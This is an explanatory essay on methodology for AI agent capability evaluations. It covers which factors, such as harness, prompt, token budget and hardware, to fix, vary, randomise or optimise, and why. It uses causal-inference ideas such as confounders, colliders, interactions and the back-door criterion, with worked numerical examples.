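# Choosing which factors to control in AI capability evaluations when their interactions are unknown

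## What an evaluator has to hold fixed, vary or leave alone

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. An evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, grades the results and reports a score, usually the percentage of tasks solved. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and buyers and governments use them to decide which systems to adopt or worry about.

Many of the most closely watched tests now involve agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, running commands, reading the output and trying again. The software that lets it do this is called the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. It builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and controls when it stops. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. Each attempt at a task is called a trial.

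When two models get different scores, the cause may be a difference between the models or something else about the evaluation. A factor is anything about an evaluation that can take different values and might change the score, and its setting is the value it takes in a given run. To control a factor is to hold it at one setting or to adjust for it afterwards in the analysis. Trying to control every factor is problematic because factors combine in ways no evaluator fully knows, and the choice of which factors to hold fixed, and at which settings, can change which model scores higher.

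### What lies behind one score

Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, points out that a row on a leaderboard describes a whole configuration, of which the model is only one part. For an agent on a coding benchmark, the list of factors would include at least these:

- The model version and its reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, count one model at high and at minimal effort as two different models.
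- The prompt. Even a multiple-choice test leaves room here. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, looked at four public code libraries for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. It found four different prompt templates and three different default temperatures (temperature governs how random the model's word choices are).
- The harness.
- The tools the harness offers, such as a search function or a file editor.
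- The token and time budget. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates how long a hacking task, measured in human working time, the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate rose from about 2 hours to 14 when the cap went from 2.5 million tokens per task to 50 million.
- The hardware. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the loosest computing limits beat the tightest by 6 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks.
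- The task set, which changes over time. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench dropped 8 tasks and repaired 19.
- The answer format. One grader that Anthropic describes rejected "96.12" because the key had more decimal places.
- The scorer. On a benchmark called AgentRewardBench, Huang reports, human experts' labels put Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, while labels from a small OpenAI model put OpenAI's own GPT-4o first.

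An evaluator who has kept the results can change the scorer after a run, but not the other factors. Terminal-Bench bases its version numbers on this difference. Changing the tasks or the agent's resources requires running every model again, while changing the scorer only requires rescoring the saved results.

Scores also vary when the setup stays the same. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) defines a rerun as running the same model in the same harness on the same tasks again. The noise floor is how much the score varies between reruns, and smaller effects are hard to detect. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on a coding benchmark and found that the score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they picked. Many published improvements are only 2 or 3 points, so some could be noise.

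### Confounders, mediators, colliders and interactions

Evaluators often use "confounder" for any unwanted influence on a score. In causal inference, the word has a narrower meaning: a common cause of the thing compared and the outcome. On a public leaderboard, for example, the team submitting an entry can be a confounder because it picks both the model and the harness. If well-funded teams tend to pick model A and also tend to build good harnesses, model A will look better than it is.

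Comparing only entries that share a harness is enough if teams choose only the model and the harness, but not if they also choose the token budget. As VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) explain in *On the definition of a confounder*, statisticians used to call a variable a confounder if it was associated with both the thing compared and the outcome, but controlling for some variables of that kind creates bias where there was none. Their own definition starts from sets of factors. Write *A* for the thing compared (here, which model an entry uses) and *Y_a* for the score the entry would get if its model were *a*. A set of factors *S* is enough to adjust for if *Y_a* is independent of *A* given *S*. This means that among entries with the same values of *S*, knowing which model a team picked doesn't help you predict how well the entry would have done with any given model. A confounder is a member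 of some such set that would no longer be enough if any factors were dropped.

Later sections use a related but stronger idea, the sufficient set. Once the factors in a sufficient set are fixed, the other factors no longer affect the outcome.

A mediator is a factor through which the model itself affects the score, such as how many steps it takes or how much it writes. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Forcing both to use the same number would remove part of the difference between them. Sometimes an evaluator wants to remove a mediator's effect. AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark, scored a model by how often a judge model preferred its answers to a reference model's, and longer answers won more often. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) adjusted the scores for length. The method, as *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, fits a regression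 that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, then sets that difference to zero. The adjustment raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

That is decent evidence that the correction helped for that purpose. But if a model always writes more than the reference, there are no data on how it does at equal length, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) warns that the corrected score can then be badly wrong. The same problem would arise with an agent that never finishes a task within the token count of the agent it is compared with.

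A collider is a factor that two others cause, and selecting on it can create a false association between them. *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (2022) explains that the remedy for confounding is to adjust for a common cause, but that a common effect should be left unadjusted. The evaluation group METR had this problem when it rated tasks by how long they take people, because it averaged only the successful human attempts. Success depends on both how much work a task takes and how quick the person is, so on hard tasks the successes come disproportionately from quick people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) acknowledges that this makes the ratings too short, mostly for the longest tasks, and so understates what models can do. An evaluator who discarded every run that hit a time limit would make a similar mistake, since a slow model's remaining runs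 would mostly be on easy tasks.

Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the setting of the other. Anthropic describes an example in a Terminal-Bench task that involves fitting a statistical model. Some AI models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit the machine runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and stay well below the limit. More memory therefore helps the first group but does little for the second.

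### Why most "confounders" in a controlled test are interactions

Leaderboard submitters choose their own settings, but an evaluator running an experiment can give every model the same memory, prompt and harness. Nothing then causes both the choice of model and the memory limit, so memory can't confound the comparison in the strict sense. Anthropic writes that any component of the system "can act as a confounder", but its main experiment ran one Claude model in one harness under six resource limits, which measures the effect of a setting.

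A setting that every model shares can move all the scores up or down together. Hardy and colleagues note that such a shift cancels out of a comparison, as long as every model faces the same conditions in the same proportions. Buchanan, Linderman and Re report something close to this in *Benchmarks as Software*. After they repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but the ranking barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.958). Agents with adjacent ranks can still swap places at a correlation that high, so it offers limited reassurance to anyone choosing between the top two.

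A setting can also suit one model better than another, and that effect doesn't cancel out when the two are compared. Most of what evaluators call confounding in a controlled test is this kind of interaction between setting and model. If model A beat model B with a particular harness and amount of memory, the result is sound for those conditions. The mistake is to conclude that A is better than B in general.

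Factors the evaluator can't control can still confound a comparison. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because of network traffic, though it hasn't measured the effect. If an evaluator runs all of model A's trials overnight and all of model B's at noon, a difference in their pass rates could come from the models or from the traffic.

### Two models and two harnesses

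Some invented numbers make the problem concrete. Each entry is the percentage of tasks solved.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Model B | 52 | 58 | 55 | 58 |
| A's lead | +8 | −8 | 0 | +2 |

An evaluator who uses only harness 1 finds model A ahead by 8 points, while one who uses only harness 2 finds model B ahead by 8. Averaging over the two harnesses gives a tie at 55, and giving each model its better harness puts A ahead by 2. These results differ even though no evaluator has made an error. Real evaluations produce the same pattern. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the harness can reverse the order of models on a benchmark, and *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) reports that a harness that suits one model may not suit another.

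The interaction contrast measures how far the two factors fail to add up. Take what A gains from harness 1 over harness 2, and subtract what B gains:

(60 − 50) − (52 − 58) = 10 − (−6) = 16

If harness 1 had helped both models equally, the contrast would be zero and the choice of harness wouldn't affect the comparison. With a contrast of 16, the choice decides which model leads. If the evaluator averages the results with a weight of *w* on harness 1 and 1 − *w* on harness 2, A's lead is 8*w* − 8(1 − *w*), or 16*w* − 8. That lead rises by 16, from −8 to 8, as the weight moves from harness 2 to harness 1, and the models tie at *w* = ½. If three quarters of users had harness 1 and the weights matched their share, A would lead by 4.

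An evaluator can also split the variance in the same table into components, one for each factor and one for their interaction. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes splitting agent scores this way, into parts for the model, the harness and the interaction between them. Both models average 55, so the model's part is 0. The harnesses average 56 and 54, each one point from the overall mean, so the harness's part is 1 squared, or 1. The interaction moves every cell up or down by the remaining 4 points, so its part is 4 squared, or 16. This equals the contrast only by coincidence. The interaction therefore accounts for 16 of the 17 units of variance. An evaluator who had run only harness 1 would have attributed the whole 8-point gap to the models.

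With 500 tasks, a score near 55% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If we treat the four scores as independent, the standard error is about 3.1 points for a lead under one harness and 4.4 for the interaction contrast. The contrast of 16 points and the leads of 8 would be distinguishable from sampling noise. The lead of 2 would not, so it would be unwise to rely on it.

### Which claim the score is for

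The table has several correct answers because they answer different questions. A target claim is the statement that a score is meant to support, and four kinds are common.

- Performance under one fixed setup. "With harness 1, A beats B by 8." This is the easiest claim to support and the narrowest.
- Average performance over a range of setups. "Across these two harnesses, equally weighted, A and B tie." It needs a statement of which setups count and how much.
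- Best achievable performance. "With the better harness for each, A leads by 2." This is the natural claim when the worry is what a determined user could get out of a model.
- Performance of the deployed system. A company whose product already runs on harness 2 has no use for the other column. For that company B is better by 8.

Zhang and colleagues object that people read the same score in three ways: as a fact about the model, as a measure of the field's progress, and as a fact about the agent someone might deploy. They argue that only the last is well defined without further work. Hardy and colleagues treat how well a particular model and harness fit together as signal for a buyer choosing a complete system, but as error for a researcher ranking models apart from any harness. Evaluation practice already roughly follows this distinction. Epoch AI recommends a standard harness for comparing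 models and leading commercial products such as Claude Code for measuring frontier capabilities, and it lists Terminal-Bench results by combination of model and agent software.

The same choice arises for every other factor, including the task set. *New Report*, a publication on statistical models for evaluation from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider population.

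### Fix it, vary it, randomise it or optimise it

Once the target claim is clear, an evaluator can do four things with a factor.

Fixing a factor takes the fewest resources, and it suits the scorer best, because a comparison is hard to defend if each model has a different judge. For other factors, the evaluator also has to choose the level at which to fix them. Terminal-Bench 4.0 does this well for time and memory. Its maintainers ran the tasks with generous limits, then chose limits that no longer affect the scores, including 8 hours for every task. Token limits are harder to set this way, because AISI found that scores on some benchmarks were still rising at the largest budgets it tried. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so any cap below the point where scores level off favours some models over others.

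Varying a factor systematically means running every model at each of several settings. The smallest version is an ablation, where the evaluator removes or disables one component to see how the score changes. But an ablation on one model can't show whether the component's effect depends on the model. To find such interactions, the evaluator has to cross the factors, testing every combination of settings as in the table above, and the number of setups grows quickly. Ten factors with two settings each make 1,024 setups per model, before any reruns.

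Randomising means letting chance pick the setting for each trial, and blocking means comparing the models within groups of runs that share a setting. NIST's *Randomized block designs* repeats an old rule of experimental design, "Block what you can, randomize what you cannot." The University of Texas' *Randomized Complete Block Designs* reserves randomisation for influences that the experimenter doesn't know about or can't control, and recommends adjusting in the analysis for those that can be measured but not controlled. In an agent evaluation, the order of the trials and the hour of the day are good candidates for randomising.

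Neither blocking nor randomising removes an interaction. The standard statistical model for blocking in NIST's handbook adds a treatment effect, a block effect and random error, but has no term for the interaction between treatment and block. Fitting it to the table above would show no difference between the AI models and count the 4-point interaction in every cell as error. Randomising the harness with equal odds would also produce the tie at 55, and the evaluator could see why only if they had recorded which harness each trial used.

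The last option is to optimise the factor separately for each model. Evaluators call this elicitation, which means adjusting prompts, tools and budget to bring out what a model can do. It suits claims about the best performance a model can achieve. However, the highest of several noisy scores is partly luck, so the evaluator should choose the setting on one set of tasks and report the score on another. *Harness-Bench* (2026) does this when it compares picking one harness for all models with picking one for each. Tuning effort also becomes a factor if one model gets a week of tuning and another gets an afternoon.

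A single piece of software can offer all of these options. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) compares ways of scoring a model that has answered the same questions under several prompt templates: taking the score from the first template (fixing), the mean over all of them (averaging) or the maximum (optimising). Each supports a different claim about the same answers.

Evaluators can usually leave mediators alone. If the target claim is about what a model achieves using its own approach, for example, the evaluator should let it take any number of steps within the budget and record how many it took.

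## Theory: why a list of controls cannot be settled in advance

Statisticians have argued since the 1930s that nobody can list every factor that matters. If they are right, evaluators can't agree on a setting for every factor once and reuse the list in every evaluation. Researchers in causal inference later added that even a complete list wouldn't be enough to work out which factors to control, because controlling some of them makes a comparison worse.

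### Nobody can list every cause

The statistician Ronald Fisher made this case with a tea-tasting experiment. *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (Fisher, 1956), an extract from his 1935 book *The Design of Experiments*, describes a woman who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. She tastes eight cups in random order, four of each kind, and has to sort them by which went in first. There are 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight, so someone who was guessing would get them all right about once in 70 tries.

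That calculation fails if something else differs between the two kinds of cup. If every milk-first cup also had sugar in it, she could sort them by sweetness and would get either all of them right or all of them wrong. Her chance of a perfect result by luck would rise from 1 in 70 to 35 in 70. Fisher considers it impossible, in this or any other experiment, to hold everything equal except the factor being tested, which here is the order of pouring. The cups differ in thickness, the amounts of milk are never quite equal, and the tea gets stronger between the first cup and the last. No list of such differences could be complete, because the uncontrolled causes are "always strictly innumerable".

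Agent evaluations can go wrong in the same way as the sugared tea. Suppose an evaluator runs model A on Monday and model B on Tuesday, and on Tuesday the server that supplies software packages to half the tasks is down. B will look worse, and few evaluators would have thought to include the package server in their list of controls.

Fisher also thought that experimenters control too much. Once somebody names a cause, they can usually remove most of it with more work and money, and they tend to assume that this improves the experiment. But resources are limited, so part of designing an experiment is deciding which causes to reduce, how far to reduce them, and which should be "deliberately ignored". (Fisher's safeguard against the ignored ones is randomisation.)

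Suppose, though, that an evaluator did have a complete list of 20 factors, each with two settings. Any of 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three might interact. Testing every combination would take 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 setups. At an hour each, a single model would need about 120 years of running time, and one more factor would double that.

Neither point on its own rules out settling the list in advance. Most of the innumerable causes may be negligible, and software is easier to keep constant than tea, since an evaluator can start every trial from an identical disk image. The figure of a million only matters if factors interact in large groups. If only pairs had much effect, evaluators could manage to estimate all 190 interactions. But they can't know whether larger groups matter until they have run some of the larger combinations.

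### Choosing controls requires a causal graph

Evaluators often cannot design an experiment and have only leaderboard entries that other people submitted. The standard rule for choosing which factors to adjust for is the back-door criterion, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed in 1993. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) explains it using causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each factor to whatever it directly affects.

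The graph below is for an imaginary leaderboard. Its shape comes from one of Pearl's examples, with evaluation factors in place of the letters.

- Funding → models the team can afford → model entered → number of steps → score
- Funding → harness quality
- Experience with the benchmark → harness quality
- Experience with the benchmark → prompt tuning → score
- Harness quality → model entered (teams pick a model that works well in their harness)
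- Harness quality → score

The evaluator wants to know how the model affects the score. A path is any chain of arrows that links the model and the score, whichever way the arrows point. A back-door path starts with an arrow pointing into the model. Such paths can make a model look good or bad for reasons unrelated to the model. The criterion takes three steps.

1. Rule out anything that the model affects. Here that excludes the number of steps.
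2. List every back-door path from the model to the score.
3. Choose controls that block all of them. Controlling for a factor blocks a path that runs through it, unless the arrows on both sides point into that factor. In that case the factor is a collider on the path. A collider blocks the path when the evaluator leaves it alone, and controlling for it opens the path.

This graph has four back-door paths.

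| Back-door path | No controls | Harness quality | Harness quality and funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model ← harness → score | Open | Blocked | Blocked |
| Model ← affordable models ← funding → harness → score | Open | Blocked | Blocked |
| Model ← harness ← experience → prompt tuning → score | Open | Blocked | Blocked |
| Model ← affordable models ← funding → harness ← experience → prompt tuning → score | Blocked | Open | Blocked |

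Controlling for harness quality blocks three paths and opens another. If two teams have equally good harnesses and one has less money, that team probably made up the difference through experience. So among teams with similar harnesses, the richer ones tend to be less experienced and worse at tuning prompts. The models that rich teams can afford will then look worse than they are. Also controlling for any one of funding, experience or prompt tuning fixes this.

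Call the chosen controls *S*. The evaluator compares the models within each group of entries that share the same values of *S*, then averages over the groups according to how common they are:

P(score | do(model = a)) = Σₛ P(score | model = a, S = s) × P(S = s)

The expression "do(model = a)" refers to what would happen if every entry used model *a*, rather than what happened in the entries that did use it.

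Every step of this procedure used the arrows, and the evaluator can't infer them from the scores. Suppose models A and B each did 100 runs. A had 80 long runs and 20 short ones, and B had 20 long and 80 short. Both models solved 60% of tasks in long runs and 40% in short ones, so A scores 56% overall and B scores 44%. These records fit two explanations. Teams with more money may have chosen both model A and a larger token budget, and the budget determined how long the runs were. In that case, the evaluator should compare runs of equal length, and the models tie. Or A's runs may have been long because A keeps checking its work. In that case, length is a mediator, and A's 12-point lead is a real effect of the model.

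Pearl argues that this holds in general. Correlations alone can't separate confounders from mediators, so any causal conclusion depends on a causal assumption that observational data can't test. Collecting more of it doesn't help.

*Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in the logs of AI products. Some products use a router, which sends each query to one of several models. If the router sends harder queries to the larger model, the logs can make the larger model look worse. Adjusting for the query would solve this if the logs contained everything that influenced both the routing and the outcome, but the paper leaves open whether they do. It also considers a judge model biased towards long answers. Without some unbiased human labels, collecting more of the model's judgements only gives a more precise estimate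 of the wrong quantity.

Still, evaluators don't always need to know the whole graph. Pearl shows that it is enough to control for the direct causes of the thing being compared, however complicated the rest of the graph is. On the imaginary leaderboard, those causes are harness quality and the models a team can afford. Statisticians have also found criteria for choosing controls that are valid for a whole family of graphs that the data can't tell apart. But evaluators can use Pearl's result only if a leaderboard records why each team picked its model, or something close to it.

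More importantly, evaluators can run experiments. An evaluator who assigns the models has removed every arrow into the model, so there are no back-door paths and nothing to adjust for. Pearl's assumptions are untestable only without experimental control. An evaluator can change the token budget and see whether the score changes, whereas an epidemiologist can't ethically assign people to smoke. So the argument is strong against deriving a list of controls from existing scores, but much weaker against an evaluator running new trials. The first step of the criterion, which rules out controlling for anything that the model affects, still applies in an experiment.

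### Controls that do harm

Wysocki, Lawson and Rhemtulla (2022), in *Statistical Control Requires Causal Justification*, warn psychologists against adding a control whenever they are in doubt, because the wrong control can leave an estimate more biased than no control at all. They say published studies rarely justify their choice of controls, and they want researchers to propose and defend a causal structure before choosing them.

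Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, sort possible controls by their place in the causal graph. Here are some of their categories, with examples from a leaderboard.

| What the control is | Example | Result of controlling for it |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause of model choice and score | The team behind the entry | Removes bias |
| Cause of the score only | Task difficulty | No bias, and often more precision |
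| Cause of model choice only | A discount from one developer | No new bias, but often less precision |
| Mediator | Number of steps | Hides some or all of the model's effect |
| Effect of a mediator | Size of the log file | Hides part of the model's effect |
| Effect of the score | Whether the team published the entry | Usually creates bias |

Controlling for the developer's discount can increase bias if a common cause remains uncontrolled. Suppose skilled teams prefer model A and nobody has measured skill. The discount led some teams to choose A for reasons unrelated to skill, which diluted the bias. Among teams with the same discount, the choice of model depends more on skill, so the bias grows. Cinelli and colleagues note that in linear models this control amplifies any existing bias.

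Fixing the number of steps can change what an evaluation measures, even though equal steps sound fair. Suppose model A solves 60% of tasks in about 40 steps each, and model B solves 50% in about 20. Using A instead of B therefore raises the score by 10 points. If the evaluator fixes both at 20 steps, A might drop to 45% and lose by 5 points. If the evaluator fixes both at 40, B might rise to 52% and lose by 8. Neither result measures the 10-point effect. Each measures how the models compare at that number of steps, which would be the right comparison if users faced the same restriction.

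Sorting finished runs by their number of steps is worse than fixing the number beforehand. The model and the task's difficulty both affect the number of steps, so it is a collider. As with discarding runs that hit a time limit, a slow model's 20-step runs would mostly be on easy tasks, so the slow model could look better even if the other model were better at every task.

Dropping crashed runs is another control that seems like tidying up. Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks.

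| | Solved | Crashed | Failed | Score on all tasks | Score without crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50% | 50/70 = 71% |
| Model B | 55 | 5 | 40 | 55% | 55/95 = 58% |

Leaving out the crashes turns a 5-point lead for B into a lead of more than 13 points for A. A crash is an outcome of a run, so removing crashed runs selects on the outcome. The two new percentages also cover different tasks. If A tends to crash on hard tasks, its remaining 70 tasks are easier than B's 95.

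Excluding the crashes amounts to assuming that A would have solved 71% of the tasks it crashed on, and nothing in the table supports that. Without crashes, A could have scored anything from 50% to 80%, and B anything from 55% to 60%. If B solved its five crashed tasks at its usual rate, A would have to solve 8 of its 30 to come out ahead. A could plausibly do that, so it may well be the better model when it doesn't crash, but the evaluator would have to rerun those tasks to find out. A partial remedy is to compare both models on the same tasks by using only those where neither crashed, which number between 65 and 70, though the result may not extend to the tasks that cause crashes.

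Excluding crashed runs is justified when the cause of the crash has nothing to do with the model or the task, such as a power cut at the data centre. Rerunning the lost trials is better, because it keeps all 100 tasks. An evaluator who wants to exclude crashes should point to the outside cause in the logs, and should ideally have written the exclusion rule before seeing any scores. Crash counts as different as 30 and 5 are a warning sign, because a gap that large would appear in fewer than one evaluation in 10,000 if every run had the same independent chance of crashing. The gap could still have an outside cause, such as a power failure while A's batch was running.

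If A crashes because it installs more software than the memory limit allows, the crash belongs in A's score, since a user with the same amount of memory would have the same problem. An evaluator who wants to know what A could do with more memory should rerun both models with more of it. Frauen and colleagues point out that missing ratings can similarly distort a ranking of models if human annotators tend to skip difficult or lengthy examples.

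### A factor can matter without any average effect

An evaluator who avoids harmful controls still has to find the factors worth controlling. Testing factors one by one can miss some that have large effects.

Harnesses expect a model to write its tool calls in a particular format, and prompts often include examples of such calls. Let *x* be the format the harness expects, with +1 for JSON and −1 for XML, two common ways of writing structured data. Let *z* be the format of the examples in the prompt, coded the same way. Suppose that

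score = 0.5 + 0.2*xz*

| | Prompt shows JSON (z = +1) | Prompt shows XML (z = −1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness expects JSON (x = +1) | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Harness expects XML (x = −1) | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The model scores 0.7 when the prompt and harness formats match and 0.3 when they don't. An evaluator who tests the harness format while splitting runs evenly between the two kinds of prompt will get an average of 0.5 for each harness format, and may drop harness format from the list of controls. But for any one kind of prompt, changing the harness format raises or lowers the score by 0.4, depending on the prompt.

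Starting from a default and changing one factor at a time leads to a different mistake. When the prompt and harness both use JSON, the score is 0.7. Changing either one alone lowers it to 0.3. The evaluator would correctly conclude that both factors matter, but if they added the two losses, they would predict an impossible score of −0.1 for changing both, when the true score is 0.7.

The average effect is exactly zero only if the two prompts are equally common. If a share *w* of runs use the JSON prompt, the average effect of the harness format is 0.4(2*w* − 1). With *w* at 60%, it is 0.08. An exact zero would be a coincidence, but an evaluator could mistakenly ignore an average of 0.08 even though the format's effect is five times as large under either prompt, in opposite directions.

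Testing factors in pairs can also miss interactions. Add a third factor *v*, also +1 or −1, and let the score be 0.5 + 0.2*xzv*. If the evaluator balances the remaining factor each time, the table for any two of the three shows 0.5 in every cell. Someone who tested all 190 pairs from a list of 20 factors could find nothing, even though three of them together move the score between 0.3 and 0.7.

A causal graph wouldn't help, because it has the same arrows whether two effects add or multiply. Pearl's method requires no assumption about the form of the equations. This is one of its strengths, but it also means that the back-door criterion doesn't show whether factors interact. That is a serious limit for evaluators who run their own tests, where interactions are the main concern. Software that learns the graph from data also has trouble here, because it usually assumes faithfulness, which rules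 out exact cancellations like the one in the table.

These formulas only prove that such cases are possible. How often real factors behave this way is a question for experiments.

### "The prompt" is not one factor

The argument so far assumes that everyone agrees what the factors are. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, shows why that assumption can fail, using a trial of total cholesterol. Diets keep one group of patients at a high level and another at a medium level, and the medium group is 20% less likely to develop heart disease. It would be a mistake to call this the effect of total cholesterol, because its two main components act in opposite directions. LDL promotes heart disease, while HDL protects against it. Patients can reach the same medium total with a lot of LDL and little HDL or with moderate amounts of each, and their risks may be very different.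 Better randomisation wouldn't remove the ambiguity, because the problem is the choice of variable.

Prompt length is ambiguous in the same way, because an evaluator can make a prompt longer by adding worked examples or warnings. If the examples raise the score by 6 points and the warnings lower it by 4, the effect of a longer prompt could be a gain of 6, a loss of 4, or something in between. A token budget is ambiguous too, since an agent can use a million tokens on one long attempt or ten short ones.

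Even holding the prompt fixed is ambiguous. It could mean giving two models exactly the same characters, or giving them the same instructions in the format each developer recommends. An evaluator could defend either as "the same prompt", and the two versions might favour different models.

Dong proposes that an intervention is well defined for a study if the effect of interest is reasonably definite and the intervention is a good way to identify it. The same intervention can therefore be well defined for one outcome but not for another. Changing the length of a prompt may be well defined if the question is what the prompt costs to process, because developers typically charge for input by the token, whatever it says, but it isn't if the question is how many tasks the model solves. Dong also notes that the standard framework for causal modelling includes no procedure for checking whether the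 chosen variables are suitable, so researchers have to judge that before drawing any graph.

Splitting an ambiguous factor into more definite ones often helps, but it makes the list longer. If an evaluator divides "the prompt" into five two-valued parts, such as wording, order and number of examples, a list of 20 factors becomes 24, the number of pairs rises from 190 to 276, and the number of combinations rises to almost 17 million. Publishing the exact text of the prompt also removes most of the ambiguity, but the result is then about that text rather than about prompts in general.

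### Whether it helps to write the graph down

Leeb, Jin and Schölkopf (2025), in *Causality can systematically address the monsters under the bench(marks)*, acknowledge that the available data often leave the causal graph badly underdetermined, and that the graph depends on how researchers define the factors. They still recommend drawing one. They argue that every experiment already rests on assumptions about what affects what, and that an explicit graph lets other people find mistakes in those assumptions. An imperfect graph can still be useful, and researchers can refine it as results come in.

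One of their examples is a study by Razeghi and colleagues of how well language models do arithmetic. The models did better on numbers that appeared more often in their training data. A natural graph has an arrow from a number's frequency to the model's accuracy. Drawing that arrow makes it easy to see that the study found a correlation but didn't test whether frequency affects accuracy. An unknown common cause could explain the correlation just as well. This is a sound use of a graph, but weak evidence that graphs catch errors, because Razeghi and colleagues had already stated the limitation.

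The graph for the imaginary leaderboard implies that a team's funding is unrelated to its experience, which anyone with the records could check. If better-funded teams turned out to be more experienced, the graph would need an arrow from funding to experience. Harness quality and funding would still be the right controls after that correction, which supports the view that a graph needn't be perfect.

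Other errors would matter more. If experienced teams also know which model suits the benchmark, the causal diagram should include an arrow from experience to the model entered, and those two controls are no longer enough. An analyst could detect this error from the records as well, but only if someone had recorded experience.

A graph is itself a list, containing only the factors that somebody thought to draw. An unlisted factor can sometimes be detected, for example if it affects two listed factors and produces a correlation between them that the graph doesn't allow. But a factor that affects only the score, and helps one model more than another, produces no such correlation. If it had the same setting in every run, it can't be detected from the data. Suppose both models ran in a version of the harness that happened to suit model A, and nobody thought of the version as a factor. The graph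 would pass every check, but A's lead could disappear when the harness is next updated.

Evaluators also cannot reuse one graph for every question. Leeb and colleagues list prompt wording as an example of confounding, but elsewhere they draw the prompt as a mediator between the underlying task and the model's response. Both can be right because they concern different questions, which call for different controls. An evaluator therefore has to decide on the target claim first and draw the graph for that claim.

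Evaluators can assess the risk from unlisted factors without identifying them. Frauen and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis, which means calculating how strong an omitted factor would have to be to change the conclusion. If A leads B by 8 points, an unlisted factor could reverse the order only if changing it helped B by more than 8 points relative to A. Evaluators can compare that figure with the effects of factors they have already measured. If none of those had shifted the gap by more than 2 points, a reversal would seem less likely than if the harness had shifted it by 16. Frauen and colleagues consider adapting the formal versions of this method to language model evaluations largely an open problem.

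## Theory: searching for a sufficient set and randomising the rest

An evaluator doesn't need to know every cause of a score if controlling a short list of them makes the rest irrelevant. If no such list exists, the evaluator can randomise the unlisted causes across the models, then measure how much they could have affected the scores. Both approaches have trouble with factors that stay the same in every run.

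### What a repeatable result rules out

In *Science in a High-Dimensional World*, John Wentworth (2021) imagines early scientists studying how fast a sled goes down a slope. As far as they know, billions of things could affect its speed, including the phase of the moon and foxes running through the woods. They standardise factors such as the sled, the surface and the angle, and once they hold about a dozen fixed, the sled reaches the same speed every time. They can then rule out everything that varied between those runs, including the moon and the foxes, without having to list it all.

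Searching for a sufficient set and randomising the rest is a good way to avoid testing a million combinations. Suppose an evaluator has 20 factors, and fixing three of them makes the score repeatable while the other 17 vary freely. The evaluator then doesn't have to test those 17 separately or in groups. If some of them interacted strongly, the score would have changed when the relevant combination came up, provided there were enough runs for it to come up.

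The argument is easier to check in the notation of information theory. Let *Y* be the score, *S* the controlled factors and *Z* any other factor. The conditional mutual information is how much learning *Z* reduces uncertainty about *Y* for someone who already knows *S*:

I(Y; Z | S) = H(Y | S) − H(Y | S, Z)

Here H(Y | S) is the uncertainty about the score, in bits, that remains once *S* is known. The set *S* is sufficient if I(Y; Z | S) = 0 for every *Z*. If *S* predicts the score perfectly, H(Y | S) is zero and no other factor can reduce it, and if the prediction is almost perfect, other factors can reduce it only slightly.

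For benchmark scores, standard deviations are more convenient than bits. Suppose that with *S* fixed, the score has a standard deviation of 1 point between runs. A factor that changes the score by *e* points in a share *p* of runs produces a standard deviation of *e*√(*p*(1 − *p*)) by itself, which can't exceed the total. Its effect is therefore at most 2 points if it is present in half the runs, but could be as large as 10 points if it is present in only 1% of them. So a repeatable score is good evidence against common disturbances but weak evidence against rare ones, such as an occasional server failure.

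Wentworth also replies to the worry that everything affects everything else. Billions of factors may influence the slope's surface or angle, but if they affect the speed only through those two, controlling the surface and angle is enough. Similarly, the type of processor and the other programs on the machine probably affect an agent's score mainly through the time and memory the agent gets. If the limits on both are generous enough, an evaluator can mostly ignore the rest, so Terminal-Bench's approach of raising limits until they stop mattering makes sense.

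This doesn't justify fixing the number of steps, because the model affects the score partly through that number, just as network delays do.

### Accidental controls

The mutual information I(Y; Z | S) is zero for any factor that never varied, however large its effect would be. Suppose a model always solves a task with prompt 1 and never solves it with prompt 2. If half the runs use each prompt, learning which prompt a run used removes 1 bit of uncertainty about the result, so I(Y; Z | S) = 1. If every run uses prompt 1, the model always succeeds and there is no uncertainty to remove, so I(Y; Z | S) = 0, even though the model is just as sensitive to the prompt as before.

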